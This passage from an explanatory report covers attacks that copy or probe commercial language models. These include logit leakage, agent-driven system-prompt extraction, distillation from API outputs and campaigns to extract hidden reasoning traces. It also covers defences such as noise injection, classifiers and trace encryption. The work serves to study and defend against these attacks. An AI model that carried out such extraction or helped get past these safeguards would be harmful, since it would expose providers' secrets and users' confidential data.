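Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, but Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of 4,096. Their singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because designers usually pick a power of two and corrupted responses can only raise the measured dimension. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought it likely that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. This guess is reasonable but much less certain than the sizes that OpenAI confirmed.

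A thief could not do much with the last layer alone, because it converts hidden states into tokens and the earlier layers are needed to produce those states. It is also a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million weights, just under 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the next layer down, because the non-linear steps begin there. The model's width is more useful to know, since it gives a rough idea of the total size and therefore of what the model costs to run. Finlayson and colleagues doubted that even this would help a competitor improve its own model.

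They were more interested in what customers could do with it. The subspace of possible outputs works as a signature, since two different models are very unlikely to have the same one. In their tests it distinguished even successive snapshots of the same model during training. A customer could use it to check whether a provider has quietly replaced a model. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. The signature could also expose a company that sells access to another company's open model in breach of its licence, although a little fine-tuning would hide this.

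The subspace does help a copier in one way, because anyone who knows it can reconstruct the probabilities of the entire vocabulary from those of about d tokens. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 calls per prompt instead of 25,000, which would make distillation from full probabilities much cheaper, though still expensive.

### Leaks about the input

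Token probabilities can also reveal information about the model's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on a model's highest logits could predict attributes of the input that the query had not asked about. They did better than chance with as few as 100 training examples, even with only the top 20 logits, about as many as an API would show. This could matter if an application adds confidential material to a prompt and then passes the token probabilities on to its users, but it is harmless when the person reading them also wrote the input.

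A model's text responses alone can reveal its system prompt. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models about their instructions and reported success with every one. They could rarely check the results against the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if different lines of questioning produced similar text. They could check one component of Anthropic's coding tool, and the extracted text closely matched the real prompt. Similar answers are weaker evidence than a match with the real prompt, because a model might invent the same plausible instructions twice, and about 27 per cent of the models named the wrong company as their developer. In separate tests with known prompts, telling the model not to reveal its instructions lowered the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0 per cent, while a warning that described the kinds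 of attack lowered it by 18.4 per cent. It is therefore safer for companies to keep passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt.

### Which APIs still return probabilities

By late 2026 the most capable commercial models generally did not return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability setting from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, and the guide implies that log-probabilities are available then. Some earlier models also returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not always reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but often failed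 with a server error if asked for two or more alternatives. Nobody in the thread could tell whether this was a policy or a bug.

Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had stopped working overnight on Gemini 3 and 3.1. A developer asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was deliberate, and was told that models in the 3 series no longer return log-probabilities and that this was working as intended. The developer could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well. Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 4.6 returned only text.

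OpenAI's guide and the reply on Google's forum give no reason for the changes, so the changes may not be a response to Carlini and colleagues. Removing logit bias, a much smaller restriction, would be enough to protect the last layer, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that returns log-probabilities without it. Withdrawing log-probabilities entirely makes more sense as a defence against distillation, because a student model can learn more from them than from text. It might also be simpler for the provider.

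### What honest users lose

Log-probabilities have many legitimate uses. Dong proposed using them to rank autocomplete suggestions and to check whether an answer is well supported by the documents a system has retrieved. Developers also use them to decide which answers a person should review. For this, the probabilities must be well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers need the probabilities to check this, and safety testers want them too.

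Without log-probabilities, a user has to fall back on repeated sampling, and the cost adds up. A hospital that wants to know how confident a model is about each of 10,000 records might accept a standard error of five percentage points. If the true probability is typically around 24 per cent, it still needs about 73 requests per record, or 730,000 in all instead of 10,000. (For a model that reasons first, repeated sampling may be the better measure anyway, because each attempt can take a different line of reasoning. But the hospital pays for all of that reasoning 73 times.)

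Some users will do without log-probabilities if a provider withholds them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asks whether they will come back and whether anyone knows another way to score confidence. Someone replies that OpenAI's reasoning models had never offered them. Attackers can estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the restriction raises costs for them as well as for users. However, an attacker who only wants training text doesn't need the probabilities.

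### Adding noise for suspicious accounts

A provider could instead keep returning scores but make them less accurate for customers it suspects of copying. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose adding random noise to the logits behind every answer sent to an account that the provider's monitoring has flagged, while other customers get the true scores.

The difficulty is knowing how much noise to add, since an amount that barely affects one model may ruin another. Wang and colleagues measure the typical gap S between a model's highest and second-highest logits, and express the noise relative to it:

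v = σ² / S²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A model with a wide gap can take more noise before its top answer changes. For each model they then fit a curve that relates v to accuracy, so that a provider can choose a target, such as 75 per cent of the model's normal accuracy, and read off the noise required. Across more than thirty combinations of model and test, the results were typically within 1 or 2 per cent of the target.

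They also tested whether the noise hinders copying. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which answered 72.0 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The students were three smaller Qwen models, which learned from the teacher's scores on 12,042 other questions. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. In the last three columns, noise had reduced the teacher's accuracy to 95, 85 and 75 per cent of normal.

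| Student's parameters | Before distillation | True scores | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| 3 billion | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

Mild noise had almost no effect on the two larger students. At the 75 per cent setting, both ended up slightly worse than they had started, so the attacker would have wasted the queries. The smallest student still improved a little at that setting.

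An attacker can try to remove the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Averaging M responses divides the standard deviation of the noise by √M, so sixteen responses reduce it to a quarter. In a test with image classifiers, a copy trained on noisy scores reached 50.0 per cent accuracy with one query per picture and 60.4 per cent with sixteen, almost matching the 60.5 per cent it reached without noise. In the terms of Libon and colleagues, the attacker's query budget grows sixteenfold while the data budget stays the same. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the scores for a given input. With this defence, the copy reached only 50.3 per cent even with sixteen queries per picture. The attacker then has to find or write near-duplicates of each input, which raises the data budget as well.

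Caliber suits a company that sells a classifier, such as a fraud detector, better than it suits a chatbot provider. Wang and colleagues tested it on image labels and on scores for multiple-choice answers, and they leave free-form text to future work. The most prominent distillation campaigns collect text, from models that mostly don't return scores.

The method also depends on flagging the right accounts. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag more of them because a mistake only degrades the service instead of cutting it off. But the setting that stopped the two larger students from learning anything also reduced the teacher's accuracy from 72.0 to 53.1 per cent. A customer flagged by mistake would pay for a 7-billion-parameter model and get worse answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter one gives unaided, possibly without knowing it. Wang and colleagues therefore want providers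 to audit their detectors for bias and to keep the method out of safety-critical systems.

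## Copying a model's capabilities by distillation

A distiller trains a separate model on the teacher model's answers, without trying to recover the teacher's weights. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, used algebra to recover one layer of a commercial model.

### From prompts to a trained student

The distiller first chooses prompts, since a student model improves mainly at the kinds of task it is trained on. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) ran a small version of the whole process with 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests such as stories and summaries.

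Someone without a supply of prompts can have a model write them. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) started with ten questions and answers about Wikipedia topics and had ChatGPT produce 6,000 more. They also gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers that other people had posted online. OpenAI could not have detected this second collection through monitoring, because it required no requests to OpenAI.

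The distiller then collects the responses and filters them. A program can compare mathematical answers with known solutions, run code against tests, and delete duplicates. To catch subtler mistakes, the distiller can use the teacher model to check the data, which CNAS counts as a separate method of distillation.

The distiller then fine-tunes the student on the remaining examples. Jiang's teacher was Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student was an older Qwen model with seven billion weights. Jiang went through the dataset three times and trained only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation than adjusting all seven billion.

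Some distillers go on to reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher can score them. A simple program can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but CNAS points out that only a very capable model can judge whether a large codebase kept every feature when it was converted to another programming language.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that using another model as a grader matters much. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that scores from a model are a messy signal and that the strongest models cost too much to use at the scale of reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks DeepSeek collected too few samples for more than a small experiment.

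### Learning from probabilities and from text

The original form of distillation requires the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible answers, as well as the answers themselves. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, training a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. An image classifier will almost never mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. Learning both probabilities teaches the student something about which objects resemble each other.

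Such probabilities are often so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. In the example of the tablets, the probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent for "food", "water" and "milk" (at T = 1) become 51, 31 and 19 at T = 2. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, training minimises

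L_soft = −T² Σ_i p_i(T) log q_i(T)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections to the student by a factor of T², and the T² in front compensates for this. That matters when the developer also trains the student on known correct answers, because otherwise every change of temperature would upset the balance between the two.

A distiller who has only the teacher's text uses maximum likelihood instead, which means adjusting the student until the teacher's answers become as probable as possible. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

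L_text = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Suppose that the student currently gives the three drinks and foods 40, 30 and 30 per cent. At T = 1, both methods push each logit in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability. If the teacher happens to write "food", the pushes are as follows, in percentage points:

| | food | water | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the teacher's probabilities | +27 | −6 | −21 |
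| Learning from the word "food" | +60 | −30 | −30 |

Training on the text pushes "water" down as hard as "milk", although the teacher assigns "water" more than twice the probability. If the teacher answered the same prompt thousands of times, the pushes in the second row would average out to those in the first. But in long answers, almost every run of tokens occurs only once, so a student trained on text gets a noisier signal and needs more text.

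Hinton and colleagues showed how much a small "student" network can learn from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On a test of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and the student made 146 when trained without it. The student made only 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities at T = 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. After they corrected its tendency to predict 3 too rarely, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

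Training a student to match a model's full output probabilities requires the model's weights or an API that returns scores for the whole vocabulary, but training it on the model's text outputs by maximum likelihood requires only query access. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original distillation technique is impossible through today's APIs, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation.

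### Distillation inside laboratories

Developers often distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reviews recent technical reports and finds the classic arrangement, a large teacher and a small student, in Google's Gemma 3. A newer use is to combine specialist models. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V4 by training separate experts for different subjects and distilling them into a single model. NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

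These companies mostly use on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and the teacher models assess every token of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole answer, so the student gets much less guidance from each attempt. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba reported that for Qwen3 the method gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time. The method requires the probabilities that the teacher would assign to the student's tokens, so a rival with only text access can't use it and can't distil the model as efficiently as its owner can.

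Outsiders often have permission to distil models too. CNAS mentions that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how a Western laboratory learned legally from Moonshot's open Kimi model when building its own model, Inkling, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, therefore treats authorisation as the key distinction.

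### What the answers cost

Suppose that a distiller wants 10 million responses of 2,000 tokens each and pays $25 per million output tokens. These three numbers are assumptions. The bill is

10,000,000 × 2,000 = 20 billion tokens

20,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $500,000

Twenty billion tokens is a realistic quantity, since Lambert gives that size for a fine-tuning dataset behind Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model. The cost depends heavily on the length of the responses. For the Chinese campaigns against Claude, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Ten million exchanges of that length would cost $2.5 million to $6.25 million if every token were charged as output.

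Training a leading model costs far more. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection that it will exceed $1 billion by 2027. If a training run costs $300 million, the distiller's half a million dollars is one six-hundredth of that.

That comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the $500,000 covers only the raw answers. The distiller also has to pay for input tokens, for answers that the filter rejects, and for the student's own training. Writing good prompts takes money and time as well, and Lambert says that getting them is often the hardest part today. A distiller that the provider has banned must also pay for fraudulent accounts and middlemen. The largest omission is the cost of pre-training the student, which has to happen before distillation can help. A company that wants a leading model of its own must either pay for that pre-training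 or start from an open model.

In another respect, the comparison understates the saving, because a developer spends a great deal on experiments before the final run and a follower may be able to skip some of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compared three companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took up a minority of each company's research computing budget. If followers saved on experiments, they should devote a larger share to the final run. Only MiniMax fit this pattern out of the two Chinese firms, so Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive.

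### What a student learns

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues published the best-known study of distillation through an API. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their conclusions were sceptical, even though human raters in blind comparisons judged about 70 per cent of the best student model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

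On factual questions, however, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 per cent to 15 per cent after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT on general conversation. ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. The model had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did too 81 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for a model without imitation training. It also sounded authoritative whether or not it was right.

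Narrow imitation worked much better. The same 13-billion-weight model scored 27 per cent after training on the 6,000 questions that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pre-training, and that a broad copy would need a better base model or a far larger and more varied dataset.

Later distillers had both. DeepSeek trained Qwen models on about 800,000 answers from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these answers contained 4 billion tokens, some 27 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. At $25 per million tokens, that much text would cost $100,000. The table gives the results in per cent. AIME and MATH are tests of competition mathematics, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

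| Model | Weights active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability in science. It scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, which isn't far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This fits the explanation from 2023 that a small model can learn a way of working through problems but has less room for facts. The students could already do some mathematics before distillation, so not all of these scores can be credited to it.

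The threat model depends on whether DeepSeek's student models learned from R1's probabilities or from its text. Epoch AI says they learned from probabilities, but Hugging Face describes plain fine-tuning on R1's written reasoning. Hugging Face is probably right, since the training data was a fixed set of 800,000 written examples, which suits fine-tuning. If so, an outside customer with access to the reasoning traces could have done the same thing.

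Worked steps are especially valuable for mathematics. In Jiang's experiment, the student solved 67.8 per cent of a set of competition problems after training on full answers, but only 31.4 per cent after training on the final results alone. Removing the working did not harm the student's programming, because a finished program, unlike a final numerical answer, already contains most of the work.

Epoch AI found that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, and it warned against relying on single tests because the two results differ so much. It guesses that the reduction for broad capabilities is several-fold, but the evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how the Allen Institute built it.

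#### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question more systematically, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts real text, and fitted a formula of this form:

L_student = L_teacher + c × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

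N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The second term is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. But the factor c is larger for a better teacher and for a weaker student. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and beyond some point it makes the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

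The same experiments showed that distillation has no advantage over ordinary training once the student has enough data and computing power, and that it isn't worth training a teacher just to produce one student. Distillation is worthwhile when a suitable teacher already exists and the student's budget is limited. A company with few chips and access to a rival's API is in much the same position. The experiments covered pre-training on the teacher's full output probabilities, so the numbers don't carry over to fine-tuning on text.

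People who fine-tune on text have run into a similar problem. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that one would not expect. A provider that withholds only its newest model may therefore hinder distillers less than it hopes.

### Whether safeguards survive

A student model can learn to refuse if its training text contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that the more their students imitated ChatGPT, the less toxic language they produced, because they learned to refuse as ChatGPT does. That test measured offensive text, so it is weak evidence of whether a student would refuse someone determined to get help with a weapon.

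A distiller who keeps only correct solutions to coding tasks removes any refusals before training. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* refers to research suggesting that distillation can erode safety training, but gives no figures. Input and output filters, monitoring and account rules don't carry over to the copy because they are outside the model.

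### How much distillation explains

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close behind American ones with much less computing power, and people disagree about how much of this they owe to distillation. The American government attributes the most to it. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies pointed to the scale of the distillation campaigns since 2024. They also recognised distillation as a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

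The practice is almost certainly common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). It is harder to establish whether distillation is decisive. CNAS argues that capable firms in a cutthroat market wouldn't put so much effort into it without some benefit. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". CNAS suggests that these companies have few alternatives because China's industry for expert-written training data is weak.

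The firms' behaviour is weaker evidence than CNAS takes it to be. If the data costs a few million dollars, a company would sensibly buy it even for a modest improvement, so its willingness to pay doesn't show whether the improvement is modest or essential.

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but he would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories can do. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the beginning of post-training. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the student's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Lambert thinks distillation is contributing less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

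*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case. It argues that distilled answers give a model a cheap start, but that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which is limited by the supply of varied practice tasks and reliable scoring. DeepSeek's work on R1 showed that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, although less efficiently. The post also argues that Western companies distil from human experts, whom they pay through data suppliers, and that China has plenty of experts of its own. The author admits not knowing how developed China's data-supply industry is, and CNAS's argument relies on this point. Both sceptics have a stake in the debate, because Zyphra also distils from other models and Lambert builds open models partly from other models' output.

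Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how much companies use distillation with how much they would lose without it. A firm may use it every day and still be able to replace it within months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies could do with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States. They think distillation's influence is plausibly significant, but the American-derived part also includes smuggled chips and espionage, so even a good estimate of that part wouldn't show how much distillation contributes.

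Benchmark scores can't show whether a model's capabilities came from distillation either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming, which CNAS concedes could mean either that these skills are easy to distil or that the companies prioritised them. SCSP likewise warns that convergence does not establish causation. It places Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 on an index of more than 50 benchmarks, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert reckons that Fable 5 came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot must have got that close by other means, which may have included distilling earlier Claude models.

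A controlled experiment would be more informative, even with smaller models than the leading ones. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on a stronger model's answers and a second copy on the best of its own answers, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The sceptics' account implies the second copy would largely catch up. CNAS expects early gains to compound, because a model that starts out solving harder problems has more to learn from during reinforcement learning. To test these predictions, the researchers would have to keep training both copies well past the point where the first one leads.

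A real interruption of access would be another test of the agencies' view. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent laboratories than for big technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have valuable data of their own. The agencies' view would look much stronger if American providers shut distillers out and Moonshot and MiniMax then fell steadily further behind while ByteDance kept pace.

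## Hidden reasoning and attempts to extract it

Anthropic says distillers want Claude's reasoning traces more than its answers, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI has guarded its traces since at least September 2024, when users who asked its new "Strawberry" models about their reasoning said the company had sent them warning emails. PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes one user who claimed to get a letter for any prompt that mentioned a "reasoning trace".

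Providers have reasons to hide reasoning traces besides preventing copying. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) notes that a trace can contain user data, confidential material from the conversation and the output of software tools. The trace may also include harmful details that the model left out of its answer.

### Summaries and encrypted blocks

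The API returns the full trace as an encrypted block of text, sometimes with a readable summary. The customer's software (the client) can't read this block, but stores it and sends it back with the next request.

The client has to do this because the provider keeps no copy of the reasoning between requests. Suppose an agent is booking a trip and works out that the traveller must arrive before noon. It then asks a timetable service for trains. The client sends the timetable to the model in a second request, along with the conversation so far, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to choose a train. Without the trace, it would have to repeat that reasoning at the customer's expense, and it might reach a different conclusion.

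Panfilov and colleagues give three purposes for the design. Encryption keeps the trace confidential, so competitors can't collect traces in bulk. An authentication tag, a short code that the provider computes from the block's contents with a secret key, protects the integrity of the reasoning. If anyone alters the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider can reject it. Without this check, a customer could steer the model by rewriting its earlier thoughts. The design also saves the provider the expense of storing every customer's traces on its own servers.

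Encryption only prevents people who hold the encrypted block from reading the reasoning trace directly. The model still needs the decrypted trace as input to continue a task, and it can repeat that input in its output. Keeping the trace confidential therefore also depends on training the model not to repeat it and on filters that detect when it does.

### The campaign of July 2026

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a coordinated attempt to extract its models' reasoning. The activity began on a small scale on July 1 and jumped on July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests. OpenAI investigated further and found over 15,000 users with similar prompts, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI称其遭遇有组织蒸馏，将矛头指向月之暗面* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI had blocked the whole operation by July 28.

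The users averaged about four requests each over the two busy days, so a limit on requests per account would hardly have affected them. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, points out that 16,000 is the number of attempts, not successes. Even if every attempt had worked, those two days would have produced a fiftieth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models. That is a small dataset for a company building a general model, although it could be useful in a narrow field.

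OpenAI could not tell whether all the activity was connected, but it attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the announcement gave no technical evidence for this attribution, and OpenAI told him that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". That is plausible, because publishing such evidence can help other groups avoid detection. But without it, outsiders have to rely on the word of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot.

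Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, and his article, published the same day, includes no reply. China's commerce ministry had rejected the American government's broader distillation allegations on September 9. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The ministry's statement came three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so it doesn't answer the specific claim about Moonshot.

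OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. In August, Panfilov and colleagues had exposed protected reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, including 182 passwords, keys and other credentials in session logs that users had shared publicly.

### What an exact trace adds

Hiding traces makes sense as a defence only if students learn much more from them than from the summaries customers still receive. OpenAI tested this by having a teacher from its Astra class of models carry out programming tasks and defensive security work. The researchers then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries a customer would see and the other on the exact traces. Both students then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

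日本時事新聞 gives the students' percentage scores on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. These scores are for the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

| Test | Stage of training | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
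| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student with exact traces did better in all four comparisons. OpenAI's conclusion about safety was that the teacher's traces improved the student's ability to attack software even though the teacher had done only permitted work.

After light reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries beat the other student's earlier scores on both tests. A distiller that can't get exact traces may therefore be able to recover much of the lost performance with more training, if it has enough chips.

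It is unclear whether further training would close the gap. Reinforcement learning narrowed it from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench. Javaheri and colleagues' success with rebuilt traces doesn't settle the question, because their student models had more than the summaries to learn from.

The order reversed when the students had less room to reason. With an allowance of about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench and the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6 per cent. The latter may have learned the teacher's habit of reasoning at length and run out of tokens. If so, exact traces are most useful to distillers who can also run the finished student for a long time on each task. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

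Anthropic found a gap of similar size in ordinary programming. Students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, according to 许. The students with full traces failed on about 30 per cent fewer problems. Both companies' experiments suggest that exact traces are valuable, but a competitor would probably still want a model that scored 71.8 per cent.

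### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI described its defences on November 20, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. The company trains the model to recognise and refuse attempts to obtain its reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. The model must still answer ordinary requests for explanations, which can be hard to distinguish from extraction attempts. A student asking how to solve an equation and a distiller asking for the model's working may use similar words.

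Separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check the input for extraction attempts and the output for leaked reasoning. They also check the values that the model passes to software tools, because reasoning could otherwise leave the system in a tool request even if none appeared in the answer.

OpenAI also changed the API, which now ties each trace to the conversation that produced it and limits which OpenAI models can read it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. The company also looks for coordinated groups of accounts and bans them.

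To measure the effect, OpenAI had attacker models try to extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, with the defences it had at its release in September, and from GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. The average success rates were:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

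An attacker who can choose will use the easier option. The success rate of the best option has fallen sixtyfold, from 54.0 per cent to 0.9 per cent. To collect 100,000 traces, a distiller would previously have needed about 185,000 attempts and would now need about 11 million. Finding enough accounts for that many attempts, and keeping them open, would be a serious obstacle.

These rates offer less protection if a single trace is valuable, for example because it contains a password. If attempts succeed independently of each other with a probability of 0.9 per cent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

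1 − (1 − 0.009)ⁿ

which passes one half at 77 attempts. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI might close the account before the attacker got that far.

#### What six attacker models can show

The test used six attacker models, which had only the information available to an outside user and adapted their approach to the responses they got. This makes the test more demanding than replaying a fixed list of old attacks, which a provider can pass by preparing for those attacks alone. The large drop is good evidence that OpenAI has closed the routes these models could find.

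However, one of the six attackers could have done much better than the average, and a real distiller would use that one. For example, if all six made the same number of attempts and five always failed, an average of 0.9 per cent would mean the sixth succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time.

Six language models may also share blind spots. The people behind the July campaign had weeks to develop their method, which OpenAI called novel, and a strong reason to keep trying. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after blocking that campaign, yet more than half of the test's attacks on earlier reasoning succeeded against the model's original defences. Stopping the people who use a method evidently doesn't guarantee that the next model will resist extraction.

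The two columns differ in both the model and the defences, so comparing them can't show which change helped most. The test also doesn't cover distillers who train on summaries or rebuild traces from them, because these distillers don't need to extract anything.

Anthropic has tried to measure extraction in real traffic instead. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. This figure reflects what actual attackers do, which a simulation can only approximate. But a company can count only the extraction it recognises, so an unnoticed new method would make the defences look better than they are. OpenAI's simulated attacks don't have this problem, since OpenAI knows about every attempt in its own test.

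### What honest users pay

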